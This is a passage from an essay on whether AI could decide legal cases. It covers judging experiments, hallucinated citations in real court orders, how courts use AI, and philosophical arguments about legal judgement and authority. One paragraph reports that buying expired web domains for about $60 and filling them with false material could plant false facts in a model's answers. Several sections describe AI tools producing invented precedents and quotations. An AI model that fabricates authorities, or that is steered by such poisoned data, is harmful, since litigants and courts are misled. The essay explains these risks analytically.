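The judges followed the law 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would on a question with two possible answers, but their results varied across the eight versions of the case. In two versions, every judge followed the law. Judges also followed the law somewhat more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, though that difference could have been due to chance. Sympathy made no significant difference to how often either the judges or GPT-5 followed the law, so the sympathy effect in the war crimes case looks less like a general habit of judges.

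Half of the test also depends on an assumption about South Dakota law, where a standard requires the court to weigh a dispute's connections with each state. A judge who thought the place of the accident mattered most would have counted as wrong. Klerman and Spamann acknowledge a related flaw, that the rule and the standard differ in content as well as form. A judge who simply believes that people should live under the law of their home state would appear to follow the law in South Dakota and ignore it in Wyoming, for reasons unrelated to how strictly each state words its law.

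The same feature of the design may explain the lowest scores. A model that always chose the state of the accident would score 50%, because it would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. GPT-4.1 may therefore have followed a fixed rule instead of guessing at random.

GPT-5's perfect score is still impressive, but it comes from one narrow question. The original experiment was also public before Posner and Saran ran theirs, so it may have been in the model's training data. Judges usually have clerks and lawyers' briefs to help them with a technical point like this one.

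OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 less than four months later, so claims about what AI can do in court go out of date quickly. The newest model in the judging experiments described here is GPT-5.2, and there appear to be no published results for models released in late 2026. Those models would probably do at least as well on the car crash case, but scores on it have already reached 100%, so it can no longer show whether models are improving.

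### When strictness is a fault

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a "formalist", meaning that it applies the legal rule and ignores everything else. They don't claim that their results make AI the better judge. If applying the rule is a judge's whole job, as Kieffaber's textualists think, GPT-5 outperformed federal judges by 48 percentage points. Legal realists hold that judges also consider fairness and consequences, and perhaps should. On their view, a judge who never departs from a rule will sometimes do an injustice that a wiser judge would have avoided.

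Suppose the repair statute lets a tenant withhold rent only if she reported the fault in writing. Our tenant reported the broken boiler by telephone, and the landlord admits he took the call. A strict judge would evict her. A more flexible judge might let her stay, because the requirement is meant to make sure the landlord knows about the fault, and he did know. A test like *Silicon Formalism* would record the second judge's decision as an error.

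Posner and Saran accept this point about their own data. According to Computertrends, they say that when the law is a standard, judges who seem inconsistent may be deliberately trying to avoid morally or socially wrong results. In his lecture, Posner pointed out that students, like the models, are strict, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

This is a good question, but it is weaker as an argument than it seems. Students differ from judges in several ways besides strictness, including their lack of experience. The experiments also don't show that the judges improved anything by departing from the law. Judges who can bend a rule for someone deserving can also bend it for someone they merely like. Whether a war crimes defendant seems likeable has no obvious bearing on a legal appeal. If that is what moved the judges, they were showing the kind of favouritism that Volokh hopes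 AI would remove.

A much larger study suggests that models struggle to combine rules and fairness. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) ran six experiments with short case descriptions, collecting about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the rule against justice in each case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice.

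Asking for reasons or showing precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models. The models became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for the parties, or when asked to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people.

If models behave like this, their decisions depend heavily on the instruction. Changing one sentence at the top of the prompt can take the same system from evicting the tenant because she telephoned to letting her stay, perhaps ignoring the statute. Whoever writes that sentence makes a legal decision that affects every case the system decides. Katz and Zamir's models were not the strongest of 2026, so newer systems may strike a better balance. GPT-5's results in the car crash experiment don't suggest this, but its instructions there were only to apply the law.

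Posner and Saran suspect that the models' rigidity comes partly from their training texts. Judges don't always give their true reasons in their opinions, and textbooks describe an idealised system in which judges follow the law and never make it. A model trained on these texts learns what Posner calls the "official story" of judging. Developers also add safeguards, and one of these seems to favour following the law. If this explanation is right, training on more legal text won't make a model decide cases as human judges do, though whether it should is a separate question.

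In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog summary of their first study, Posner and Saran (2025) conclude that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them. They had Claude, an AI system, write the summary and then edited it lightly.

### Unstable readings of ordinary words

Many legal disputes are about what a word means to ordinary people. In a 2024 insurance case, a US appeals court had to decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked an AI model and described the exchange in a separate opinion. He found the answer helpful, although the court decided the case on other grounds.

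The argument for doing this is that models have read more ordinary English than any judge, so they might supply evidence of how people use a word. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that the hope of using such evidence to limit judges' subjective choices is a false promise. Kolt cites several other sceptical papers, including Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) and Waldon and colleagues' *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2025). Another, *Not Ready for the Bench* (Purushothama and colleagues, 2025), finds that models' legal interpretations are unstable and "uncalibrated to human judgments".

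An interpretation is unstable if it changes when nothing relevant has changed, for example when the same question is asked in a different form. It is uncalibrated if it doesn't track what people think. If 55 people in 100 would call the trampoline landscaping, a model that is almost certain either way misrepresents their views, even if its answer matches the majority's.

Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports a test that put more than 800,000 queries about the interpretation of texts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The answers were inconsistent over time and often arbitrary. The researcher who presented the results concluded that models fail an "ordinary reader test" because their design involves random and arbitrary choices. She also cited work by Google researchers on how outsiders can influence a model's training data. Someone who spends as little as $60 on expired web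 domains and fills them with false material may be able to plant a false fact in the model's answers. An insurer in a dispute over a landscaping policy would have a reason to do this.

The choice of model can also decide a case. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, reports that models differ on when a party has broken a contract and what it then owes. Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that one ought to keep or an option to perform or pay compensation. A court that buys one model instead of another may therefore be taking a side in that debate. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, though his conclusion does little to promote it.

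These findings seem to clash with GPT-5's perfect consistency on the car crash, probably because the tasks differ. In the car crash study, the model had to pick one of two states under a doctrine that the researchers thought gave a clear answer. Whether something counts as "landscaping" depends on the vague boundary of an everyday word, with no such doctrine to settle it. The tenant's case contains both kinds of question. A model might reliably apply a rule that heating repairs must take no longer than ten days, but give inconsistent answers about whether seven weeks was "reasonable" during a shortage of spare parts.

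Some of the instability could also disappear with better models, or if a court fixed one model, one wording and one set of settings. Fixing these would guarantee that everyone got the same answer, but the choice of wording would still be arbitrary, and people would stop noticing it. Human judges also disagree about what words mean, so a test that compares a model's variation with theirs is more useful than one that only shows that the model's answers vary.

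### Scoring without an answer key

Hard legal cases usually have no answer key, so researchers who want to score AI on them have to choose something else to compare its answers with. That choice largely determines what the score means.

One way to assess AI's legal decisions is to compare them with the average human judge's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) measured how far the models' and judges' criminal sentences were from the judges' mean. Every model came closer to the mean than the judges did. The paper concedes that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that models that do better than judges on this measure are "closer to any plausible ground truth".

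Being closer to the judges' mean sentence makes a model more accurate than the judges only if that mean is itself about right, or if the model's sentences centre on the same mean with less scatter. Suppose two judges give a burglar four years and eight years. Each is two years from their mean of six, while a model's sentence of five years is only one year from it. But if the right sentence was eight years, the judges missed it by an average of two years and the model missed it by three. If the judges are all too harsh on burglars, a model that copies their average will be too harsh every time.

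The study still supports using AI to reduce luck in sentencing, which benefits defendants even if nobody can say what the right sentence is. Anyone who faces the Miami asylum lottery would prefer a system that reliably gives the average decision to one that might give the worst.

In a Stanford study, Salinas et al. (2026) had law professors compare answers from AI models with answers from their colleagues, without knowing which were which. This resembles the blind panel that Volokh proposed. The professors preferred the AI's answers and flagged 3.53% of them as harmful, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers.

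But the AI was acting as a tutor, not deciding a dispute between two parties. An answer can explain the law on repairs excellently without settling whether a particular tenant may stay. The professors were also judging text, which language models are unusually good at producing. Salinas et al. say that a separate model can reliably mark answers from additional systems, which would make larger tests much cheaper. Under full delegation, though, AI would be approving AI, and nobody would notice if both applied the same mistaken standard for a good answer.

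Katz and Zamir work around the lack of agreed correct answers by changing the circumstances of a case and observing how decisions shift. This shows what models and people respond to, but it can't show who responds correctly. That depends on how much a sympathetic tenant or an unjust rule should matter, and people disagree about this in ways that experiments can't settle. A test could still rule out a terrible judge, such as one that misreads the statute or decides the same case differently on different days. Among judges who pass, a score mostly measures how closely they agree with the people who designed the test.

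None of these experiments tests fact-finding as a court does it, because the researchers tell the model what happened. Wills and his co-authors come closer by testing whether the order of the evidence sways GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in simplified criminal cases, as earlier research found it sways judges, but they still write the evidence themselves. In the eviction case, the hard part may be working out whether the heating was off for seven weeks or whether the tenant refused to let the plumber in. A model that gets those facts wrong could wrongly evict the tenant even if it applies the law perfectly.

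### Invented cases in real judgments

In practice, the most visible failures have been citations of cases that don't exist. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations, and a made-up precedent looks much like a real one. IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge* cites a Thomson Reuters Institute search covering 30 June to 1 August 2025, which found 22 cases where a court or an opponent had spotted non-existent authorities in a filing. The count excludes any that went unnoticed.

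Judges have made the same mistake. In 2025, the office of a federal judge in New Jersey used AI to draft an opinion with factual errors and invented quotations, which lawyers found. That year, a law clerk for Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, also used a generative AI tool to draft an order in a case about a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) lists the order's faults: a non-existent appeal decision, the wrong parties, made-up passages of the statute, and declarations by people who did not exist. Wingate called the errors "clerical" and said they had not affected his core legal reasoning.

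The appeals court disagreed. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that on 22 October 2026 a three-judge panel cancelled Wingate's injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge. The panel wrote that Wingate's court, or perhaps its AI, had "ignored and manipulated governing law". In Oklahoma, a state judge has told an investigator that he did research with ChatGPT and issued an order with two citations to cases that don't exist.

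These incidents are better evidence about human review than about what AI can do. In each case a person had the authority, training and duty to check the draft, and signed it anyway. A court in which AI drafts and a human approves can therefore be less safe than it appears. The incidents are weak evidence about a flawless system, or even the best current ones, because people were using general tools carelessly.

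Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) describes a New York Senate bill that would forbid judges to use fabricated legal authority in their decisions. Despite the headline, this provision would not stop judges from using AI that cites only real cases.

Judge Nancy Rosenstengel in Illinois went further on 30 November 2026 and banned AI from oral argument in her courtroom. A lawyer for a disabled worker had read answers to almost all her questions off his phone. She found no invented citations in his written submissions, but objected that he never paused to assess whether the answers were accurate or served his client. He replied that AI helps workers take on companies with far greater resources.

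### What courts and arbitrators use AI for

Judges mostly use AI for more mundane tasks. In one US survey, more than 60% of judges said they had used AI in their work, according to an April 2026 Washington Post report quoted by Althouse (2026). She doubts the figure because it depends on what the judges thought "used" meant and what they were willing to admit. In the same report, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, calls AI "an extra set of eyes" and says it instantly produces a chronology of events that would take his clerks up to an hour.

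About 25 judges from Pennsylvania and neighbouring states are taking part in a pilot project run by the University of Pennsylvania's law school. They mainly use chatbots to speed up administrative work such as scheduling trials, according to World Journal's *費城聯邦法官試用AI輔助審案 引發疑慮* (November 2026). They also use them to draft jury instructions, and some use them to summarise the facts of a case. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, thinks judges currently have only unsatisfactory options and proposes a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, in which they could try the strongest models.

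In July 2025, Justice Elena Kagan of the US Supreme Court praised Claude's analysis of a difficult dispute over a defendant's right to confront witnesses. She was commenting on a lawyer's published experiment and did not say she had used Claude to decide a case. In England, the appeal judge Colin Birss said in September 2023 that he had used ChatGPT to write a paragraph of a ruling, and called it "jolly useful". He already knew that area of law and could tell the text was right. By January 2024, judges in England and Wales had cautious official approval to use AI in writing opinions.

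Chinese courts have gone further in making AI part of their daily work. Some use software that compares a judge's draft with the results of similar cases and issues a warning if the draft differs too much. In June 2024, a court in Shenzhen introduced a system based on a language model that can draft judgments. China's Supreme People's Court said in December 2022 that AI must not decide in place of a judge. Judges can still decide against a warning, but a judge who has to explain every departure to a superior has a good reason to follow the software.

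Brazil's Supreme Federal Court developed a program called Victor in the late 2010s to sort incoming appeals by legal issue. In December 2024 the court added MARIA, a generative system that drafts summaries. If a sorting program misclassifies an appeal, the error can affect whether anyone reads it properly.

Private arbitration has moved closer to AI judging. The American Arbitration Association, which handles a large share of private dispute resolution in the United States, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. According to techyes' *Ai judges arbitration*, the system takes only disputes that the parties can argue entirely on documents. A human is involved at every stage, including the final award. Posner thinks AI judging may well spread in arbitration before it does in the courts. Documents-only disputes also avoid tasks that the experiments never tested, such as deciding which of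 two witnesses is lying.

### Laws that AI drafted

AI has also been used to draft laws. In 2023, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre had ChatGPT write a bill to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. His colleagues could have amended or rejected any part of it, so humans formally made the law. But the council passed it unanimously before he revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

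Kolt mentions two larger plans. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write laws on a national scale, and ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with it. These plans are weak evidence of how well AI drafts law. Nobody seems to have compared AI-drafted laws with human ones in the way that Posner and Saran compared decisions. That would be harder, because researchers can score a judgment at least roughly against the statute, but they can check a new statute only against a constitution and people's ideas about what would be good.

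### The Estonian robot judge

Estonia's Ministry of Justice said in February 2022 that the country had no project to develop a robot judge and no ambition for one. It said it was looking at ways to automate procedural steps in the courts. The ministry was denying a story, in circulation since 2019, that Estonia had built or was building a robot judge for disputes worth less than €7,000, with an appeal to a human. The French article on *Silicon Formalism* repeats the story as background.

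Other reports of robot judges tend to be similarly exaggerated. In 2019, the Beijing Internet Court introduced a "virtual judge" with a synthetic face and voice, but it guided people through procedure. Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, writes that numerous courts around the world have adopted "automated adjudicators" and judicial "employees", though the significance of this depends on what those terms cover. There appears to be no well-documented example of a jurisdiction that lets AI decide contested court cases with no human involved.

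In uncontested cases, German courts have for decades used largely automated processing to issue simple payment orders. A creditor states a claim, and the court sends the debtor an order without checking whether the debt is real. If the debtor objects in time, the dispute can go to a human judge, but if the debtor never opens the letter, the creditor can obtain an enforceable order without any judge having considered whether the money was owed.

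## Legal judgement: whether there are answers for a machine to find

Researchers who test AI on hard legal cases have no answer key, and legal philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether one could exist. Legal questions can have better and worse answers whichever side is right, but what people would hand over to AI depends on what makes an answer better. A machine could search for an answer if the law already contains one, but otherwise someone has to choose it, and under full delegation the machine would.

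### Vehicles in the park

In a 1958 essay, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule clearly forbids cars, but whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is less clear. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this uncertainty about how general words apply "open texture".

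Hart argued that careful drafting can't remove open texture. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. A council that bans vehicles to keep its park quiet is thinking of cars and motorbikes. When a child arrives in an electric toy car, someone has to decide how much quiet to give up for the child's fun. The council never made that decision, so nobody can find it in the wording of the ban.

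The AI legislature's table of repair periods would have open texture too. For example, it is unclear whether "ten days for heating in winter" applies when a boiler warms the bedroom but not the kitchen. An AI legislature could anticipate far more cases than a human one and settle them beforehand, which is roughly what supporters of the legal singularity hope for. This would shrink the penumbra, but the legislature would still have to choose between the landlord's money and the tenant's comfort for each new entry, only earlier.

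On Hart's view, full delegation therefore hands over a choice wherever the rules don't settle a case. That choice can still be wise or foolish, so the premise that there are answers to find still holds. But the rules don't supply the aims that guide the choice, and Davis (2019) notes in *Artificial Wisdom?* that Hart did not think those aims had to be moral, so judges could fill the gaps in pursuit of "the most evil aims".

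### Dworkin's ideal judge

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that judges are free to choose when the rules don't settle a case, arguing that law contains principles as well as rules. One of his examples was an 1889 case in which a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned. The will was valid, and the statute made no exception for murderers, but the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought this principle was already part of the law. If the judges had invented it, the grandson would have lost his inheritance under a rule made after the murder.

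Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman skill, learning and patience, to show what finding the answer would involve. Davis describes the method as combining fit, which is how well a reading of the law matches existing statutes and precedents, with justification, which is how morally attractive that reading is. A judge has to make the two assessments together, because she needs both even to decide whether to rely on a statute's wording, its history or its place in the wider legal system.

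In the eviction case, Hercules might find two readings of "a reasonable time" that fit the earlier decisions. One excuses a landlord who is waiting for spare parts, and the other requires him to lend the tenant heaters in the meantime. Hercules would ask which reading makes the best moral sense of housing law as a whole. Dworkin believed this question has a right answer even if lawyers never agree on it.

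If Dworkin was right that legal questions have one right answer, a good enough machine might be Hercules, his imaginary ideal judge. *Dworkin's dream* proposes that deep learning could produce a superintelligence that makes this theory possible. But Dworkin thought the answers existed even without such a machine, so a superintelligence would only make them easier to find.

A machine that can read every published housing decision has an obvious advantage in assessing fit, but justification is much harder to check. Suppose two companies each build a Hercules with a perfect command of the precedents. One gives more weight to secure homes and the other to owners' control of their property, and they disagree about the heaters. Dworkin would say that at most one of them is right. To know which, if either, people would have to make the moral judgement themselves, which they would have stopped doing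 under full delegation.

### Predicting judges and replacing them

Much legal software does something simpler than either philosopher had in mind. It uses past decisions to estimate what a court will do next. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had a similar idea in 1897, when he wrote that by "the law" he meant prophecies of what courts will in fact do. *On the path to AI* (Grant and Wischik, 2020) compares his legal philosophy with machine learning.

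A prediction is much more useful to the tenant than to the judge. If 80 out of 100 tenants in her position won, the tenant should probably defend the claim. But Hart pointed out that a judge who applies a rule treats it as a guide to her decision, not as a forecast of her own behaviour. She can learn something about her colleagues from that figure, but she still has to work out whether this tenant should win.

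Davis (2018), in *Law Without Mind*, makes the same distinction using the example of a self-driving car that is about to hit a group of pedestrians and can avoid them only by driving off a cliff with its passenger. Estimating how many people would die in each case is a technical problem, but deciding whether the car should sacrifice its passenger is a moral one. Likewise, an AI could predict legal outcomes better than any lawyer without settling how anyone ought to interpret the law. Davis names this imaginary AI Hercules, which is slightly confusing because Dworkin's Hercules decides cases rather than predicting them.

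If forecasting a ruling is treated as the same task as deciding a case, testing a program by its accuracy becomes circular once it replaces human judges. Suppose that, before the handover, judges had ruled for the tenant in 60 out of 100 cases where a shortage of parts delayed a repair by seven weeks. A program that always forecasts the more likely result would say that the tenant wins, and with human judges it would be right 60% of the time. When the program replaces the judges, its forecast becomes the decision, so it is right every time. It would also be right every time if it said that the landlord wins, so its accuracy is no longer evidence of whether it decides well.

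The record also changes. After another 100 cases, the tenant has won all 100, and a program trained on those decisions would treat a question that divided human judges as easy. Weber quotes an executive at a legal analytics company who had a similar worry in 2019, wondering whether people would start to short-circuit the legal process once "the numbers do the predicting".

The designers could break the circle by setting the program to predict what the last human judges would have decided. But this would tie the law to those judges' views for as long as the system ran. In 2080, the program would be predicting what a judge from 2030 would have thought about a heating system invented since then. No decision could show that the prediction was wrong. People's ideas of a decent home would probably also have changed, as they did when hot running water went from a luxury to a necessity.

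A better reply is that an AI judge could work out which side has the better case from the statute, the evidence and the arguments, without predicting anyone's decision. GPT-5 already did something like this in the car crash study, where it was asked to apply the law rather than guess how judges had voted.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a text, but this describes how the model learns, not what its answers are about. Law students also learn by reading what judges have written, and they sometimes conclude that the judges were wrong.

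The reply raises another problem, which is how developers would teach a system to reason well about law. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a program can play against itself millions of times and become better than any human. The law has no comparable way to score an answer to a hard case. Deakin and Markou quote two AI researchers, Giovanni Sartor and Karl Branting, who wrote in 1998 that no simple rule-following or pattern-matching program could model what judges do, because judges must find "reasonable and acceptable solutions" to cases in which the facts or rules are controversial. Today's models are far from simple, and a system that reasons escapes the circle, but its developers still have to decide what counts as reasonable, and acceptable to whom.

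### Davis's argument about the first person

Davis, then a law professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks this standard may have to come from people. He assumes that AI will eventually surpass humans at every factual task, including predicting what courts will do and persuading them. He then argues that people could still have a permanent role in law if three premises are true:

1. Legal practice sometimes requires moral judgement.
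2. Moral judgement requires a first-person standpoint, the point of view of someone who has experiences and makes choices.
3. Machines cannot have such a standpoint.

He presents this as the beginnings of an argument and says that he has not fully defended any of the premises.

The premise about legal practice has the most support, because rival schools of legal philosophy accept it for different reasons. Natural lawyers, among whom Davis counts Dworkin, think judges need moral judgement to say what the law is. Legal positivists think the content of the law ultimately depends on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted. Some positivists, including Hart, think those facts can make morality relevant. For example, the US Constitution's ban on cruel punishments may require judges to decide whether a punishment really is cruel, or only whether people thought it was when the ban was adopted.

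Stricter positivists deny that morality is ever part of the law, but they still allow judges to use it. Joseph Raz compared this to a British court applying Polish law, which doesn't make Polish law part of British law. Scott Shapiro accepted that a judge who applies a test of unreasonableness may have to make a moral judgement. The tenant's statute contains such a test. A legislature could replace the test with a fixed number of days, but it would then have to make the moral judgement itself.

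Davis starts his defence of the second premise from the gap between facts and values. No number of facts about boilers can establish how much a landlord owes his tenant. *Robojudges* distinguishes instrumental reasoning, which looks for the best way to reach a goal, from purposive reasoning, which supplies the goal. An AI system can do the first, but something has to give it a goal. People could give the system general moral principles, thousands of examples with the right action marked, or both, with rules for resolving conflicts between them. In each case, he argues, the system would work from people's perceptions of morality and would have none of its own. It would need new human input whenever circumstances or values changed, or when the people who supplied the examples turned out to be wrong.

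This premise is less secure. Human judges also get their values from parents, teachers and older judges, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them. Davis could reply that a person can examine an inherited value and see for herself that it is mistaken. But he allows that moral questions may have objectively right answers. If they do, a system might find them reliably without any experience of its own. A colour-blind greengrocer can pick out ripe tomatoes with a light meter. Someone with normal sight had to calibrate the meter, which supports Davis, but the meter may now sort tomatoes better than that person can. It is unclear whether morality resembles colour in this way.

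The premise about machines is the weakest. Davis observes that science has not explained consciousness, free will or the sense of being a single self, while everything a computer does appears to have a scientific explanation. He discusses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for matching symbols and produces replies that would convince a native speaker. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

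But brains are physical too, and nobody knows how they give rise to minds. If the lack of an explanation showed that computers cannot be conscious, it would seem to show the same about brains. Searle did not deny that a machine could become conscious, and Davis says only that there is reason to doubt it. The doubt is reasonable, but it is a weak reason for a permanent limit on AI.

### Whether a missing standpoint would matter

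Volokh would judge an AI court only by its opinions, which seems to make Davis's argument irrelevant. If a first-person standpoint improves decisions, a judge without one should write worse opinions, and a blind panel should notice. If the panel never notices, Davis has to say that the standpoint matters even when the decisions are equally good. He would then be disputing the results premise (that only the quality of the result matters), not AI's ability to decide cases.

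Davis's point about changing values is harder for Volokh to dismiss. A system could match the panel's moral views this year and lag behind them in twenty years. Repeating the competition would reveal this, but only if the panel members still had moral views of their own and had kept thinking about them. Volokh's scheme takes moral judgement away from human judges but still uses the panel's moral judgement to choose the machine. Full delegation would remove the panel too, so Davis's argument is a stronger objection to full delegation than to Volokh's proposal.

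The legal paradise scenario assumes that AI decides well. Davis could object that this assumption makes no sense if deciding well requires moral judgement and machines are incapable of it, but that objection depends on his weakest premise. A safer objection is that people who had given up making legal and moral judgements could not tell whether they were living in a legal paradise or in a society whose machines had been getting worse for decades.

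### Law as computation

Weber and Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels and Nijmegen, are among the main critics of treating law as something to compute. Markou writes that Aidid and Alarie class Hildebrandt as an "essentialist" and Weber as a rule-of-law theorist.

Hildebrandt (2017), in *Law As Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, accepts that machine learning may be much better than older, logic-based systems at predicting the content of the law. But in a passage that Deakin and Markou quote, she warns against mistaking "the mathematical simulation of legal judgment for legal judgment itself". She argues that real judgement depends on people being able to contest any interpretation in light of the legal system as a whole.

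Simulating a storm makes nobody wet, but simulating a sum means actually doing the sum, so whether a simulation falls short depends on what it simulates. Legal judgement resembles both. Working out whether seven weeks exceeds ten days is a calculation, whatever method a machine uses. Ordering a tenant to leave is an act that changes her rights, and Hildebrandt (2021), in *The Nature of Rules Inferred by Way of ALI*, describes law as something that people do with language. An AI court's order would also change the tenant's rights if the legal system recognised it, but whether the system should recognise it is a question of legitimacy.

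Hildebrandt's point about contesting interpretations therefore seems more important than the difference between real and simulated judgement. The point is a serious objection to software that only reports that the tenant has a 60% chance of winning, but it is weaker against an AI court in which the tenant's agent can challenge the landlord's reading of the statute and the judge can revise its interpretation. That would still be an argument about what the law means, even though no people would take part in it.

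Weber assumes for the sake of argument that the legal singularity arrives, and imagines software that can tell anyone exactly how the law applies to them. People can get its answers only by running it, because nobody understands how it works. He then distinguishes two reasons for wanting law to be predictable, which he calls the weak and strong forms of predictability. Thomas Hobbes valued predictable law because it keeps the peace and lets people plan. John Locke also wanted it to restrain rulers, who would have to announce their rules, defend them openly and keep to them.

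The software would satisfy Hobbes but not necessarily Locke. The tenant could learn from it that she must leave on 3 March without having any way to understand the rule or argue that it is a bad one. A dictator's law can be predictable in this sense. Weber cites Raz, who compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife effective whether its owner uses it well or badly.

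Supporters of the singularity also promise to remove human discretion, which they see as a source of arbitrary decisions. Weber replies that discretion and arbitrariness are different. In his view, power is arbitrary if it has no firm connection to the public's interests and no credible claim to the public's consent. A machine that never exercises discretion could still apply rules that are arbitrary in this sense, in every case.

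His other concern is universality, the principle that law applies to everyone as a member of the same community. Data science treats each person as a unique collection of data points. If software calculates a separate repair deadline for every flat, the tenant and her neighbours no longer share a rule that they could oppose together. This loss is real, but it is a matter of degree, because human law already treats people differently according to their income, age or disability.

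Weber wrote in 2020 about software that gives answers without intelligible reasons. Language models can explain a decision in plain English, which would meet part of Locke's demand if the explanation gave the true reasons. But a clear explanation can hide the true reasons, as human judges' opinions sometimes do. Chesterman (2022), in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, argues more broadly that the use of AI in Chinese courts implies an instrumental view of law, in which the parties to a case become means to an end. A court that evicts people quickly and accurately to clear its backlog could treat them as means even if it gave each of them excellent reasons.

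### A deadline missed in hospital

Suppose the tenant has fourteen days to tell the court when her heating failed, or she loses her defence. Her agent can file documents, but she has to recall what happened in December herself. On the third day an ambulance takes her to hospital with pneumonia, and she comes home on the seventeenth.

If the statute accepts late evidence when there is a "good reason", an AI judge should handle the case easily. It could check the hospital's records in seconds, while a human judge with four minutes to read the file might not get to the doctor's letter.

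If the statute has no exception, the seventeenth day is clearly too late, because "fourteen days" has very little open texture. But a clear rule can still produce a bad result. Replying to Hart in 1958, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked whether the ban on vehicles would stop local people from mounting a Second World War truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but keeping it out would not serve the rule's purpose. Similarly, the deadline exists to stop tenants from stalling, which this tenant was not doing.

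Aristotle called the remedy for such cases equity, which corrects a law when its generality leads to the wrong result. He thought the judge should decide as the legislator would have if he had known of the case. Dworkin's Hercules might find that the law already excuses people who could not have complied. Hart could say that the law is clear and that the judge faces a moral question about whether to apply it. On either view, the tenant should probably be allowed to give her evidence.

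Equity doesn't obviously require a human. An AI system can compare a rule's purpose with its effect, and the models in recent experiments may have applied rules strictly because of their training and instructions. The AI legislature could add an exception for hospital patients, but the next tenant might miss the deadline because her mother was in hospital, so the AI judge would still need to recognise exceptions that nobody had listed.

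Mercy is different, because it means sparing someone who has no right to be spared. Suppose the tenant was never ill and ignored the court's messages for seventeen days. She has no excuse, but it is January and she has a young daughter. A merciful judge might let her stay anyway.

An AI judge could also be lenient, but it is hard to say how it should decide when to be. If it spares every tenant with a child in January, it has in effect made a rule, and landlords may then refuse to rent to families. If it spares some tenants at random, the others can reasonably complain. Human judges have the same problem, but it is easier to overlook when hundreds of them each show mercy occasionally. Mercy is also harder to justify here than when a state reduces a punishment, because the landlord bears the cost.

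One argument for leaving mercy to humans draws on the work of Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, which Davis discusses. They argue that in a democracy the people who pass judgement must also be subject to the law, an idea they call "role-reversible judgment". Unlike an AI judge, a human judge can lose her home after falling ill and ignoring her post, so she can imagine herself in the tenant's place as someone who might end up there.

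Davis admits that the idea needs some idealising, since judges and criminal defendants tend to come from very different groups. A judge who owns her house outright is unlikely to face eviction, and imagining herself as the tenant may make her harsher if she is sure that she would have opened the messages. An AI judge would need some other ground for leniency, such as evidence of what happens to children who lose their homes in winter. Such evidence may be a better reason to let the family stay than a judge's sympathy, although the tenant might still prefer to hear the decision from someone who had once missed a deadline.

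## Legitimacy: whether law made by machines can bind people

Suppose a retired housing judge reads the tenant's case file, correctly concludes that seven weeks was too long, and writes an order that lets the tenant stay. The landlord can ignore it. A serving judge may know less about housing law, but her order binds him even if she gets the case wrong.

Being right is therefore not enough to make a decision binding. This challenges the results premise, which holds that only the quality of the decision matters. A supporter of full delegation could reply that the neighbour lacks authority only because letting just anyone issue orders would lead to worse results overall.

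### Authority as a service

That reply fits the theory of authority in Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which he called the service conception because it treats authorities as serving the people who obey them. On this view, someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by deciding for yourself.

Raz modeled authority on an arbitrator. Two people who can't agree take their dispute to a third, who decides it using the reasons that already applied to them. Her ruling then replaces those reasons. The loser can't weigh it against his own opinion of the case, because he went to an arbitrator to stop relying on that opinion.

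The tenant and her landlord both have reasons to settle the boiler dispute fairly, and each is a poor judge of what is fair. If an AI court would judge this correctly more often than they would, they do better by obeying it. Raz's test does not require the court to be human. An AI system might even have wider authority than a government. Raz thought official drug safety rules might not bind an expert pharmacologist, who understands the drugs better than the officials do, but nobody could claim that exemption from a system that knew more than any pharmacologist.

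Raz set a limit, though, which he later called the independence condition. For some decisions, deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. A matchmaking system might choose a better husband for the tenant than she would, but she still has good reason to choose her own. The same is true of many private legal acts, including marrying, making a will and deciding whether to sue a brother. Few people feel this way about how many days a landlord has to mend a boiler. Under the service conception, an AI court could therefore have authority over the repair dispute even if an AI agent had none over the tenant's choice of heirs.

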